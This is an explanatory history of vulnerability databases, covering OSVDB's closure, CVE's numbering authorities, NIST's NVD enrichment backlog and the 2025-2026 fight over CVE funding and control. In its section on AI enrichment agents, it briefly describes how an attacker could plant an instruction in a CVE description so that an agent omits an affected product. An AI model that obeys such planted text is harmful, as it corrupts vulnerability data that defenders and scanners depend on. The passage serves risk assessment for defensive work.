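MITRE could in principle have looked for volunteers if it needed more people, but the best-known volunteer-run vulnerability database was failing that same spring.

The security researcher H.D. Moore announced the Open Source Vulnerability Database (OSVDB) at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2002. *OSVDB, FIN, and Lessons Learned* (jericho, 2020) explains that the idea was for security professionals to each give 15 minutes a week. A thousand of them would have supplied 250 hours a week, about as much as six full-time employees, and could have added details from their own experience.

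Hardly any volunteers came, and new ones tended to leave within a week. Until late 2007, jericho and one other volunteer did more than 95 percent of the work. They could keep up with CVE's output and add flaws that CVE lacked, but they couldn't complete the entries to their own standard.

The project also didn't find much money. Security companies copied the data into their own products without contributing, and one that was clearly earning a lot from it offered $20. After December 2007, individuals could still use the data for free but companies were supposed to pay for a license, and few showed any interest. Some sponsors left because readers didn't click on their advertisements. Others wouldn't sponsor a database that needed improvement, even though the improvements depended on sponsorship.

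Volunteers ran OSVDB in its early years, but from 2011 a company called Risk Based Security paid staff to enter the data and gave much of it back to the public site. With much help from the paid staff, OSVDB passed 100,000 entries in November 2013, when CVE had about 58,000. But the free site competed with the company's paid product, and potential customers asked why they should pay for data they could copy from OSVDB. In May 2015 the company moved to a new data entry system and stopped updating the public site, and months later nobody had complained.

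OSVDB's leaders permanently closed it in April 2016, after software problems that they had no developers to fix and then hardware failures. They ruled out any offers of help in their closing statement, which SecurityWeek quoted in *OSVDB Shut Down Permanently*.

The leaders blamed a lack of support from the industry. Some users replied that the database had never been very open, since they couldn't download a full copy and, by one user's account, could make only ten free automated queries a day. Those limits may have put contributors off, but the license change can't have been the original cause of the lack of support, because almost nobody had helped for years before it. One of the project's first researchers, quoted in CIO's *Open-source vulnerabilities database shuts down*, recalled that the team struggled to find programmers and began to "sour on the community." The paid database continued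 after the free public version closed.

### How numbering by CNAs works

MITRE instead recruited organizations that already had a reason to do the work. A supplier has to investigate and announce flaws in its products anyway, so assigning a number adds little work. The program had 23 CNAs in April 2016, 40 in early November and 47 by Christmas. The new ones included Huawei, Yandex, South Korea's national response team and one individual, the researcher Larry Cashdollar. Seifried's DWF, a would-be rival to CVE, also joined the program within months.

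The program published a set of rules for CNAs in November 2016 and has revised them since. In the 2024 version, the CVE Program divides up the work as follows:

1. Each CNA writes a scope statement that says which flaws it will number. A supplier's might read "Supplier X's products only." A research company's might cover whatever flaws it discovers, except in products that belong to another CNA. A supervising organization called a Root approves the statement, and MITRE gives final approval.
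2. The CNA whose scope fits best, usually the supplier, has the first chance to assign an ID. If it passes over a public flaw or doesn't answer within 72 hours, the Root decides whether there is a vulnerability.
3. If there is, the Root directs another organization to assign an ID within another 72 hours. That organization may be a second CNA with a suitable scope or a CNA of last resort, which has a much broader scope than an ordinary CNA. MITRE is a CNA of last resort.
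4. If CNAs dispute who covers what, their Root tries to settle it first. The dispute can then go to a top-level Root, which supervises other Roots, or to a council of Roots. The CVE board has the final say.

A public flaw that qualifies for an ID should therefore get one within about six days. A flaw that is still secret has no such deadline, and if the supplier refuses to number it, the finder has to go through a separate dispute process. A frustrated finder could trigger the 72-hour deadline by publishing the flaw, perhaps before a patch exists, which coordinated disclosure is meant to prevent.

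Roots also review CNAs that break the rules seriously or repeatedly, and the board can expel those CNAs. When a CNA of last resort is short of resources, it may skip some of the duties other CNAs have, such as telling the supplier about the flaw. Flaws in obscure software, whose makers are unlikely to be CNAs, are therefore likely to get the least attention.

### What CVE gained and lost

CVE gained a lot of capacity, adding 6,447 vulnerabilities in 2016 and 14,714 in 2017. Software can't have become more than twice as insecure in a year, and VulnDB had already counted nearly 15,000 flaws for 2015, so much of the increase was probably CVE catching up. Some of the 2017 records were late. In a later email in the same board thread (2017), jericho complained that MITRE had just released a dozen IDs for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that dated back to the previous September. But the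 growth continued after any backlog was gone, and CVE added about 29,000 vulnerabilities in 2023.

The program also benefited from suppliers' access to their own code, which lets them tell whether two reports describe the same flaw and which versions contain it. A supplier that is a CNA can also put the ID in its first announcement without telling MITRE the details beforehand, so fewer people know about the flaw before it is patched.

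Records became less consistent as a result. Deciding when to split or merge flaws had been hard for one team applying one set of rules, and now dozens of organizations were doing it. Even a capable supplier could produce a thin record, as Microsoft did for the EternalBlue flaw in 2017. It isn't clear that MITRE's own work was much better. In April 2017 jericho sent MITRE a long list of cases in which CVE had broken its own rules, including those on splitting and merging, and complained of "declining quality" in its assignments.

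Suppliers were also now judging flaws in their own products. A company may prefer to call a flaw a minor bug, or to describe it so vaguely that customers don't worry. It can also leave products it no longer supports out of its scope statement, although people may still use them. The right of appeal to a Root helps only when an outsider knows about the flaw and is willing to argue. AI companies that have since become CNAs for their own products have the same conflict of interest.

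Still, the alternatives in 2016 were to rely on a team that couldn't keep up or on volunteers who didn't come forward. An uneven record was better than none, because the list's main purpose is to give each flaw a name.

### The House inquiry

In March 2017 the US House Energy and Commerce Committee, prompted by press reports of the delays, wrote to the Department of Homeland Security and MITRE asking for CVE's contracts and any reviews of the program. MITRE didn't tell the CVE board. After a CNA told jericho about the letter, jericho raised it on the board's mailing list in May. Williams, another participant, asked why MITRE had said nothing for almost six weeks.

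The committee's Republican leaders sent their findings to the department and MITRE in August 2018. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Cybersecurity Strategy Report* (2018), the department had awarded or modified CVE's contract 30 times in nearly seven years, or about once every three months. Defense Daily reported the amounts in the letters:

| Year | CVE funding |
|---|---|
| 2012 | $6.7 million |
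| 2015 | $1.7 million |
| 2016 | $4 million |

CVE lost three-quarters of its funding while it was outgrowing its ID format. MITRE's March 2016 explanation mentioned the boom in connected devices but not the loss of funding. The committee mainly blamed unstable funding and management.

However, one comparison suggests that more money alone wouldn't have fixed CVE. jericho thought CVE's budget absurdly large, and put it at over $1.5 million a year together with OVAL, a related MITRE project. By jericho's account, that was more than three times what Risk Based Security spent, and the company found more than twice as many vulnerabilities. jericho was on the company's side of the comparison, though, and CVE also had to run a numbering system that other organizations depended on.

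The committee also found no in-depth analysis of what had gone wrong, though it had asked for every analysis that the department or MITRE had made of the program. The lawmakers called the lack of documentation "revealing in and of itself," according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers Want the Cyber Vulnerabilities Register Improved* (2018). They also argued that the contracts had encouraged short-term thinking. Managers whose contract is about to end will favor projects they can finish in time over preparing for twice as many vulnerabilities in five years.

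The committee recommended that the department give CVE its own line in the annual budget instead of paying for it through a series of contracts. Congress could still cut that line, but a cut of three-quarters would be easier to notice. The committee also recommended that the department and MITRE both review the program every two years. The lawmakers wrote that the lack of regular reviews had allowed small problems "to fester" (quoted in CyberScoop's *House panel rips CVE contracting and oversight policies*).

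In *Letters to DHS and MITRE Corporation Regarding CVE Program Recommendations*, the House Energy and Commerce Committee acknowledged that reforms were under way but objected that many treated only "symptoms." Recruiting CNAs is a good example, because it spread the work of numbering over many organizations that paid their own staff but left them all dependent on a central list that one department funded.

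Two industry groups endorsed the recommendations in September 2018, but the committee had little power to enforce them. Thomas Millar, a board member from Homeland Security's alert team, US-CERT, had pointed out in 2017 that the committee didn't oversee the department and was only asking questions. The department was still paying for CVE by contract in April 2025, when the contract nearly lapsed. Two months later, two House Democrats, Thompson and Lofgren (2025), asked federal auditors to assess the department's support for CVE.

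## 2024 to 2026: the NVD backlog

The Department of Homeland Security was still helping to fund the NVD as well as CVE. Its cybersecurity agency, CISA, provided about half of the NVD's funding in 2023. The NVD's analysts had generally kept up with new CVE records, adding the severity ratings, causes and product names that scanners need, until February 2024, when they almost stopped this work.

Cybersecurity Dive reported a count by the security company VulnCheck showing that, by late May, NIST had analyzed fewer than one in ten of the vulnerabilities published since mid-February. NIST said it couldn't reproduce the count. But according to Dark Reading's *NIST Commits to Plan to Resume NVD Work*, NIST's own dashboard showed that it had processed only 26 percent of the year's vulnerabilities. That is about what it would have processed in the six normal weeks before the stoppage.

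### Why the work stopped

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published the first full explanation of the backlog in May 2026. NIST hired nearly all its NVD analysts through one contractor, under an arrangement open only to small businesses. The trouble began in January 2021, when a larger company bought the contractor, which made it ineligible for the next contract. NIST's managers knew this by July 2022, 19 months before the work stopped.

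CISA contributed nearly $3.8 million to the NVD in fiscal year 2023 but didn't renew the payment for 2024. According to the inspector general, the chief of the division in charge of the NVD was unwilling to ask for more money, citing other priorities in the laboratory. The contract lapsed in February 2024 with no replacement. NIST's leaders transferred extra money more than a month later and signed a new contract in May, but the new analysts didn't finish training until November.

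Cybersecurity Dive reported that NIST had awarded the new contractor, Analygence, a $125 million contract in December 2023 for work in several divisions, including the Computer Security Division. The order for NVD work came five months later and was worth $865,657, with an option to extend it into July 2025 for a total of almost $1.8 million. So NIST already had a suitable contractor before the lapse, and the order cost less than half of what CISA used to contribute in a year.

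### What NIST said at the time

NIST posted its *NVD Program Announcement* (2024) in February and updated it in April. The announcement attributed the backlog to growth in software and "a change in interagency support," and didn't mention the contract. Months after the stoppage, Dark Reading still called the origin of the problem "largely a mystery." Matt Scholl, chief of the Computer Security Division, told the magazine that the main causes were reduced resources and the steady increase in vulnerabilities.

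The analysts stopped work because their contract had run out. A steady increase in vulnerabilities can't explain why they stopped in a particular month, though it helps explain why NIST never caught up. In 2026, NIST's lawyers also pointed to growth when they complained that the inspector general hadn't mentioned that the lapse coincided with the spread of AI and a rapid rise in discovered vulnerabilities.

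NIST also changed its account of the NVD's funding. In 2024 its spokesman, Rich Press, told Cybersecurity Dive that NIST had "made up for that loss of funding" by redirecting other funds. Two years later, its lawyers wrote that the NVD had received one-time transfers of $2.285 million in fiscal 2024 and $2 million in fiscal 2025, which weren't enough to cover the deficit. The first transfer replaced about 60 percent of CISA's contribution.

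The lawyers added that NIST's laboratory programs had lost about $20 million between 2023 and 2024, and that the division had asked for more resources. The inspector general still kept the statement about the division chief in the final report. Both accounts could be true if the division asked only after the work had stopped, but the lawyers did not say when it asked.

### The promise to catch up by September

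On May 29, 2024, NIST announced the new contract and said it expected to clear the backlog by the end of the fiscal year, September 30. The announcement is still on NIST's *National Vulnerability Database* page. At the start of June, the backlog was about 13,000 records. To clear it in four months, NIST needed to process about 3,250 old records a month as well as all the new ones, a total the inspector general put at about 6,200 a month.

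NIST has never processed more than 5,000 records in a month. The inspector general estimated that a fully trained team working only on enrichment could have processed about 5,300. At that rate, NIST would have finished around mid-November, assuming new records arrived at the pace implied by the 6,200 figure. But the analysts were still in training, and their managers had them answer emails and work on another program. The inspector general found no internal plan for reaching the goal. Even Press said, a day after the announcement, that the new staff alone wouldn't clear the backlog.

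In November 2024 NIST called its estimate of when it would clear the backlog "optimistic" and blamed the format of the data from outside sources, mainly CISA. In March 2025 it said that submissions had risen 32 percent in 2024 and that its old processing rate was no longer enough, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NIST’s vulnerability database logjam is still growing despite attempts to clear it*. Bryan Cowan, a researcher who tracked the NVD's output, thought NIST had improved by more than 100 percent but doubted that the backlog would ever reach zero.

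NIST raised its processing targets in May 2025 and enriched nearly 42,000 records that year, 45 percent more than in any previous year, but the CVE program published 48,171. By the end of 2025 the backlog was over 27,000 records, more than twice its size when NIST promised to clear it, and NIST hadn't set a new date for clearing it.

### Late on the flaws that attackers were using

A backlog is less dangerous if analysts analyze the most urgent records first. NIST (2026) said it had "always prioritized" the vulnerabilities in CISA's catalog of known exploited flaws, which federal agencies must fix within two weeks. The inspector general checked the 226 flaws that CISA added between February 2024 and December 2025 and that NIST hadn't already analyzed. NIST took longer than one weekday to enrich about 77 of them (34 percent).

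The inspector general came up with the one-weekday limit because NIST had told its analysts which flaws to analyze first but not how soon to finish them. The 34 percent figure also doesn't distinguish a record that took two days from one that took two months. Still, an agency with two weeks to install a patch can lose much of that time waiting to learn which of its products need it.

### How often two people agree on severity

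Severity scoring and product naming together took up an estimated 80 percent of the time analysts spent on enrichment, so the inspector general looked for ways to save time on them. The office tested whether different people would give a vulnerability the same CVSS score. It divided a random sample of 72 vulnerabilities among three of its cybersecurity specialists, so that two people analyzed each one. Both gave the same answers to all eight questions in the CVSS formula for only 8 of the 69 vulnerabilities they completed, or 12 percent. The office then tried an AI model and found about as much inconsistency.

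The 12 percent figure makes the disagreement look worse than it is. The office described it as agreement on severity scores, but it had measured how often all eight answers matched. If two people agree on each question 76 percent of the time, independently of the other questions, they will agree on all eight only about 11 percent of the time (0.76⁸ ≈ 0.11). One different answer may hardly change the score, or it may change it by a full point, as with the EternalBlue flaw. The office didn't report how far apart the final scores were, which would matter more to someone deciding what to patch first.

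The specialists weren't NVD analysts either. NIST said its analysts get several months of training and that someone double-checks every score. The test therefore shows that CVSS leaves a lot to judgment, but it didn't measure how consistent NIST's own team was.

The inspector general concluded that NIST should mostly stop scoring flaws that someone else had already scored. By August 2025, nearly 80 percent of CVE Program participants included scores in their submissions, and suppliers may have nonpublic information about a flaw. The office estimated that the change could free up about $800,000 over two years.

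The same test could support the opposite conclusion. If a score depends so much on who works it out, scores from hundreds of suppliers will be hard to compare, so it's worth paying one trained team to apply one method. NIST argued this and said that suppliers might give biased scores, but it gave the inspector general no evidence that they had. With 27,000 records waiting, the inspector general had the better case, because each time NIST rescored one flaw, it delayed the first analysis of another.

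Product names, the slowest part of enrichment, are harder to hand over. Some suppliers tried to write their own CPE statements, but even large organizations got the format wrong, and analysts had to redo the work. Anyone who wanted to add a product to NIST's dictionary of names had to send an email, which an analyst processed by hand. NIST was building a console that would let suppliers enter the names themselves.

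### CISA's parallel program

In May 2024, while NIST had no working team, CISA began enriching CVE records through a program called Vulnrichment. The program covered only a subset of records. According to Dark Reading, by about June it had enriched some 1,300 of the nearly 18,000 vulnerabilities disclosed since the start of the year. CISA also published its results separately, and a critic complained to Socket that this gave users another source to process.

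Both programs assigned severity scores, identified causes and collected references. CISA also answered a few questions that help an organization decide how quickly to act, such as whether attackers are already using the flaw and whether they could automate the attack. This method is called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). At first CISA also wrote product names, but it stopped in December 2024, partly because writing them took so long.

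CISA had invited NIST to work together and announce the program jointly, but NIST made no announcement. The inspector general counted at least 21,000 cases through December 2025 in which both agencies did the same task for the same vulnerability, and estimated the waste at about $200,000, or less than $10 a task. The larger loss was probably the analysts' time, which they could have spent on records that nobody had touched.

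NIST could have used CISA's work much sooner. From July 2024 the NVD's public pages showed CISA's severity scores and causes under CISA's name. But the analysts' system required them to fill in every field before publishing a record, and it couldn't mark a field as coming from CISA. NIST didn't want to present CISA's work as its own, so it declined to use that work for enrichment until March 2025. The inspector general found this understandable but thought it a poor reason to delay records when both agencies worked from the same public information.

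Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member who used to run CISA's vulnerability response section, argued in runZero's *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (2026) that the overlap between the two agencies might be a good hedge against funding trouble at either one. That is a reasonable design, and CISA's program did help when NIST's failed, but it was a poor backup for the NVD as a whole. CISA had stopped writing product names, the part that took longest, and both agencies used the same contractor, so trouble at that company could have stopped them both.

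### No plan, and little news

On April 12, 2024, more than 50 cybersecurity professionals wrote to Congress and the Secretary of Commerce, asking them to investigate NIST's lack of "transparent communication" about the NVD. The letter's organizer told the inspector general that neither NIST nor the Commerce Department had answered. When the inspector general surveyed the signers, 90 percent of those who replied were unhappy with how often NIST gave updates on the backlog, and 75 percent relied less on the NVD than before. People who had signed a complaint were likely to be dissatisfied, so it's more telling that 80 percent of them still thought the NVD provided data they couldn't get elsewhere.

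NIST's communication didn't improve much. Two fields on its public dashboard, including the number of records under analysis, were wrong from at least March to July 2025. At the end of 2025, NIST's latest announcement about the backlog was more than nine months old.

The inspector general also asked for the NVD's strategic plan and learned that there wasn't one. Managers said they had started writing a plan after the request. The database was 20 years old by then, and NIST called it "a key piece of the nation's cybersecurity infrastructure." NIST had known since 2022 that it would lose a contractor. A plan might have made someone responsible for replacing that contractor and for deciding in advance which records to skip if money ran short, though it wouldn't have trained analysts any faster.

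### NIST's objections

In April 2026 NIST agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a strategic plan, a date for clearing the backlog and coordination with CISA. In the same response, NIST's lawyers argued for nine pages that the draft report was unfair and incomplete.

The lawyers' main complaint was that the draft ignored the laws behind the NVD. One requires NIST to maintain a "clearinghouse" of information, and the lawyers presented the NVD as a way to meet that duty. Another requires NIST to assign severity ratings to vulnerabilities in open-source software. The lawyers also thought it misleading to compare NIST with CISA, which they believed had duplicated a job the law gave to NIST.

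The inspector general added some of these laws to the final report but kept the findings. The office replied that the laws generally don't mention the NVD or specify how NIST should run it. The lawyers had acknowledged in a footnote that "no single statute explicitly mandates the NVD." Without such a law, NIST had no deadlines or guaranteed funding for the NVD.

NIST contradicted itself on severity scores. Its lawyers argued that the law required the agency to assign them, but in its technical comments on the same draft, NIST conceded that this duty "may not require independent, duplicative calculation" for every vulnerability. Eight days before the date on the response, NIST had announced that it would stop routinely scoring flaws that suppliers had already scored.

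### Enriching only some records

That announcement, on April 15, 2026, also ended NIST's attempt to enrich every CVE record. NIST now gives priority to three groups, as listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026):

- flaws in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities;
- flaws in software that the federal government uses;
- flaws in critical software, as a 2021 presidential order defines it.

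NIST aims to enrich the exploited flaws within one business day, according to Techzine, the same limit the inspector general used in the test. Every other new record still appears in the NVD, but NIST labels it as not scheduled for enrichment. Users can email NIST to request enrichment of a particular record. NIST also stopped automatically reanalyzing records that change after enrichment, and now reanalyzes them only when it knows that a change materially affects its data.

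Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that day, "Our ability to keep up is just not there." NIST moved all waiting records from before March 1, 2026 into the "Not Scheduled" category, though it may still enrich some of them as resources allow. The inspector general had asked for a target date for clearing the backlog. The move removed most of the backlog because NIST no longer counts those records as waiting.

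CVE-2017-0144, the EternalBlue flaw, would get prompt treatment under these rules because attackers use it and federal agencies run Windows. A flaw in a program used mainly by small businesses might never get any. NIST argues that the remaining flaws generally don't pose the same systemic risk, but admits its criteria may miss some serious ones.

Just Security's *NIST Can’t Keep Up. The Whole Digital Ecosystem Will Soon Feel It* (2026) objects that the catalog of exploited flaws lists a flaw only after attackers have used it. Large companies can buy the missing data from commercial suppliers, but a rural hospital or a small town often can't. Missing data can also cause trouble for people who have already fixed a flaw. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* (2026) points out that auditors and customers who rely only on a scanner may think the flaw is unresolved or not see it at all.

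Just Security wants Congress to restore full enrichment, with tens of millions of dollars more a year and several times the current number of analysts, which it puts at 21. If NIST also had 21 analysts in 2025, each enriched about 2,000 records that year, or roughly eight per working day. At that pace, 100,000 records a year would take about 50 analysts. That doesn't seem like many for a database with about 300,000 visitors a day, but NIST would need to keep hiring as long as the number of vulnerabilities grew. *VDB Woes* (Jericho, 2026) says the two biggest problems for any vulnerability database are that analysis takes time and that the job never ends and keeps taking more time.

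Suppliers' data may fill part of the gap. In June 2026 the NVD began to show suppliers' lists of affected products, along with CISA's SSVC answers, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). A scanner that can read these lists can check for affected products even when NIST hasn't analyzed the flaw. But the quality of the lists depends on the suppliers. Microsoft's list for EternalBlue, for example, left out Windows Server 2016.

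### AI agents as analysts

On August 12, 2026, NIST asked the public how to modernize the NVD. Its request had 30 questions, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026), including which tasks NIST could safely give to AI and which needed human review. NIST also asked whether the current identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough for an AI-driven environment (ANSI, *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*, 2026).

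NIST had already started working on a solution. Its *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes a revision of the CPE naming scheme and V-etalon, an AI tool to help with enrichment that NIST plans to release publicly. NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) announced a September 17 session on using AI agents for enrichment, with early results from the NVD.

AI could help most with writing product names, which is slow and repetitive. A confident mistake there could also do the most damage, because scanners would treat a wrong version number as fact. *NIST Wants to Modernize the NVD* lists this risk and several others. A tool might miss an affected product without anyone noticing, because nobody checks what a scanner didn't flag. Models trained on earlier AI-written records could repeat and compound the errors in those records.

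An enrichment agent would also be open to prompt injection, because it has to read CVE descriptions, which attackers can influence. An attacker could plant an instruction to leave a product off the list. The post recommends that NIST publish error rates, label which data a human has reviewed, and give people a way to get mistakes corrected. The inspector general's test gives little reason to expect an AI model to resolve people's disagreements over severity scores.

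The comment period closed on October 13. In their response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek proposed four structural changes to the whole CVE system. NIST said the responses would help inform its strategic planning. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of new vulnerabilities in 2026 had passed 100,000 by November 18. That is far above the inspector general's forecast and more than twice as many as NIST enriched in 2025, its most productive year.

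## 2025 to 2026: the dispute over CVE's funding and control

On April 15, 2025, Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice president, wrote to the CVE board that MITRE's contract to run CVE, CWE and some related programs would expire the next day. This put the assignment of CVE identifiers in doubt, which the NVD's backlog had not done. Barsoum said the government was still trying to keep MITRE in the role, but warned that a break in service would harm national vulnerability databases, security tools and critical infrastructure. The letter soon spread widely on social media.

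By then the numbering authorities (CNAs) wrote most of the records and paid their own staff, but they reserved IDs and published records through systems that MITRE ran. MITRE said that the old records would remain available on the code-hosting site GitHub and that it would add no new ones. The security company VulnCheck reserved 1,000 IDs to hand out if MITRE stopped. At the 2025 rate of about 130 new vulnerabilities a day, these would have lasted roughly a week.

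CISA extended the contract that same night by using an option already written into it. The 11-month extension secured funding until March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*. A week later Matt Hartman, a senior CISA official, said CISA had faced a "contract administration issue", not a funding problem, and had resolved it before the contract lapsed.

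If Hartman was right, CISA had the money and a ready-made extension but left the decision until the last evening. That is less alarming than a decision to stop paying, but not very reassuring. The NVD's analysts had stopped work 14 months earlier because NIST let a contract run out, and a House committee had warned in 2018 that paying for CVE through a series of contracts made the program unstable.

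The contract's total value is a poor measure of CVE's cost, because the contract also paid for CWE and other programs. The bills from 2003 and 2004 also covered more than CVE.

The list kept growing after the extension ended in March 2026. In July, Tod Beardsley, the CVE board member who used to work at CISA, wrote for runZero that MITRE still handled the technical work and CISA still paid for it "on a year-to-year basis." So the people who depend on CVE may face a funding deadline every year.

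### What others built

O'Flaherty (2026) recalls in *CISA's CVE program shake-up* that many experts had criticized CVE as a single point of failure. Four efforts to make the world less dependent on one American contract became public in 2025, though at least two had begun before the scare. They differ in what would still work if MITRE stopped running CVE.

The founders of the CVE Foundation announced it on April 16, the day the contract was due to expire. They were longtime CVE board members who had spent a year planning to move the program into a nonprofit, because they thought a list used worldwide shouldn't depend on a single government sponsor. They wanted to keep the existing IDs, rules and CNAs but change who ran and paid for the program. The foundation therefore has no separate list of flaws, and it can't simply take over the existing one because MITRE runs the systems and owns the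 CVE trademark. For now it's a plan for a successor, which would be most useful if CISA or MITRE agreed to an orderly handover.

The European Union Vulnerability Database (EUVD) opened in May 2025, soon after the scare, but a 2022 EU directive on network security had already required ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to build it. The database collects information from suppliers, national response teams and other public sources, including CISA's catalog of exploited flaws. It gives each flaw an ID beginning with "EUVD" and shows the CVE ID beside it if there is one. It has separate views for critical flaws, exploited flaws and flaws whose disclosure European response teams coordinated.

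The EUVD is therefore closer to the NVD than to CVE. It could help an administrator when NIST falls behind, and it gives Europe a copy of the data under its own control. But most of its entries begin as CVE records, so it would lose its main source of new entries if CVE stopped. ENISA would then have to persuade suppliers around the world to report to it directly.

ENISA also took on a larger role in CVE. It had been a CNA since January 2024, and in November 2025 it became a Root, an organization that recruits and supervises CNAs. Its scope covers national authorities, response teams and other partners under its mandate. European teams in this group can now take questions about their scope or disputed IDs to ENISA instead of MITRE. Supervision is now more spread out, but ENISA's CNAs still publish their records to the same central list.

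GCVE changes how vulnerabilities are numbered. CIRCL, a government-backed response team in Luxembourg, announced it in April 2025. CIRCL gives each participating organization a number, and every ID the organization creates consists of "GCVE," that number, the year and a serial number. CIRCL's own number is 1, so it could call a flaw GCVE-1-2025-0001 without asking anyone, and no other participant would create the same ID by accident. The number 0 stands for CVE, so people can keep using the old names. For example, the EternalBlue flaw, CVE-2017-0144, is also GCVE-0-2017-0144.

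Each organization publishes its own records. CIRCL maintains a directory of the participants and where they publish, which a program can use to collect records from all of them. If CIRCL closed, someone else could copy the directory, and the participants could go on numbering flaws in the meantime. GCVE is the only one of the four efforts that gives people a working way to name new flaws without MITRE.

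GCVE's drawback is that two participants can give the same flaw different IDs. Its format ensures that no ID refers to two flaws, but it doesn't prevent the problem MITRE created CVE to solve, which was that one flaw could have a dozen names. CVE now limits such duplicates through its scope rules and its Roots. GCVE has no comparable authority, so someone has to notice that two records describe the same flaw and link them, as Mann and Christey did by hand in 1999. MITRE's abandoned 2016 pilot carried the same risk.

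### CISA's claim to lead

CISA didn't want to hand CVE to anyone else. Andersen, its cybersecurity chief, made this clear in the title of a blog post, *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, and wrote that the agency had sponsored the program for more than a decade. Chris Butera, who was acting cybersecurity chief in September 2026, said CISA would sustain CVE "just as we've done for more than 25 years without fail" (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). But CISA has existed only since 2018, and CVE lost three-quarters of its funding between 2012 and 2015.

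On September 10, 2025, CISA published its first plan after the scare. The agency said that CVE should stay publicly maintained and neutral between suppliers, and that privatizing it would "dilute its value as a public good." This objection was presumably aimed at proposals like the CVE Foundation's, although a nonprofit could also keep the data free. CISA acknowledged that many people had asked it to consider other sources of money, and said it was evaluating "potential mechanisms for diversified funding."

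CISA also wanted the board to represent more groups, including foreign governments, academics, open-source developers and users of the data. It promised minimum standards for records, more automation and regular performance reports. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, welcomed the plan but noticed that CISA hadn't mentioned MITRE in it. He asked whether CISA meant to take over administering the program, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

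CISA's slogan for these changes was that CVE was moving from a "Growth Era" to a "Quality Era." During the Growth Era, the program had recruited more than 460 CNAs, about 20 times as many as it had in April 2016. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led CISA's vulnerability response work, had used the slogan in September 2024, before the contract scare, when the effects of having hundreds of organizations write records were already plain. Cerkovnik, one of the plan's early advocates, left the agency in the fall of 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

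Some outsiders doubted that CISA was the right sponsor for CVE, given the agency's budget cuts. Nick Leiserson, a former White House cybersecurity official, wanted the White House to lead a move to international governance (Beard, 2025, *Former ONCD official Leiserson urges White House to foster support*).

### Four dimensions of quality

In September 2026 CISA published a framework for what "quality" should mean. It divided quality into four dimensions and suggested ways to measure them, which Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, describes:

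| Dimension | Possible measures |
|---|---|
| Program governance | How quickly the program makes decisions; conflicts of interest found and resolved |
| Participation | Number and variety of active CNAs |
| Data infrastructure | How often the systems are available, and how well they answer automated requests |
| Content of records | Share of records that meet set criteria; how often records need correcting after publication |

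CISA argued that the four dimensions support one another and that none is enough alone. That seems right, since a better form for submitting records, for example, won't help if nobody can make a CNA fill it in. But CISA offered the measures only as possibilities, with no targets or deadlines, so nobody can yet say whether the program is meeting them.

At least one measure, the number of corrections, could also mislead, because a CNA that never corrects its mistakes would look better than one that fixes them promptly. For example, the gap in Microsoft's list of affected versions for EternalBlue doesn't count against Microsoft, because nobody has corrected it.

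Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck told Starks that the program could already measure many of these things but doesn't share the results. Publishing them would cost little compared with the rest of the plan, and without a baseline, improvement will be hard to prove. Brian Fox, who cofounded the software company Sonatype, was glad that CISA saw quality as more than the text of a record. But Fox wouldn't believe in a Quality Era until the data and the decisions people base on it improved.

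Tom Alrich made the most specific complaint, that "a huge and growing percentage" of new CVE records have no machine-readable software identifier. Without one, a scanner can't reliably match a record to a product, so it may report false positives or miss real flaws.

When NIST was trying to enrich every record, suppliers seldom had to provide identifiers. NIST now routinely enriches only its priority groups, so the CNA or another organization has to provide the identifier for most other flaws.

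Alrich has a stake in the argument because he leads a group working on another kind of identifier, the package URL or PURL. A PURL names a piece of software by where people get it. For example, `pkg:npm/lodash@4.17.20` means version 4.17.20 of the package lodash from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Anyone who has the package can work out its PURL without waiting for an analyst to add it to a dictionary, as they must with CPE. This works well for open-source packages in public libraries but is harder for commercial software, which may have no public download address. Alrich's group is trying to extend the scheme to commercial software.

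The complaint is fair even if PURL turns out not to be the right solution. CISA could set a target for the share of new records with a usable identifier, and anyone could check it by counting. A higher share would also save work for the administrators who now match names by hand.

### An amendment to put CVE into law

In June 2026, Representatives Ramirez and Whitesides proposed an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, that would write CISA's role in the CVE program into law. They were responding to the contract scare, according to *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Congress has passed the defense bill every year since 1961, so members often attach measures to it that might never get a vote of their own.

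Beardsley's article for runZero compares the proposal, Amendment 812, with how CVE works now:

| | In July 2026 | Under the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge | MITRE operates CVE and CISA sponsors it | CISA has the operating authority |
| Size of the board | 21 members and 3 liaisons | At most 15 members |
| Government seats | CISA has 3 of the 24; no foreign government has one | CISA and NIST have permanent seats; foreign officials can hold rotating ones |
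| Who picks the members | The board governs itself | CISA's director appoints the rotating members |
| Money | CISA pays from year to year | Money from Congress stays available until spent; CISA may accept voluntary foreign funds |

At most seven seats would be permanent, held by CISA, NIST and designated top-level Roots. The first rotating members would serve either three or five years, so that their terms didn't all end at once. At least five of them would have to come from the existing board. CISA's director would have to consider recommendations from Congress, industry, universities and others, and could remove a member only for causes such as neglect of duty or breaking the board's rules.

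CISA and NIST would also have to write a joint ten-year plan for CVE and the NVD. Beardsley doubted that a ten-year plan was the right way to address CVE's most urgent technical problems, which include the volume of flaws that AI tools find and the loss of web pages that old records cite.

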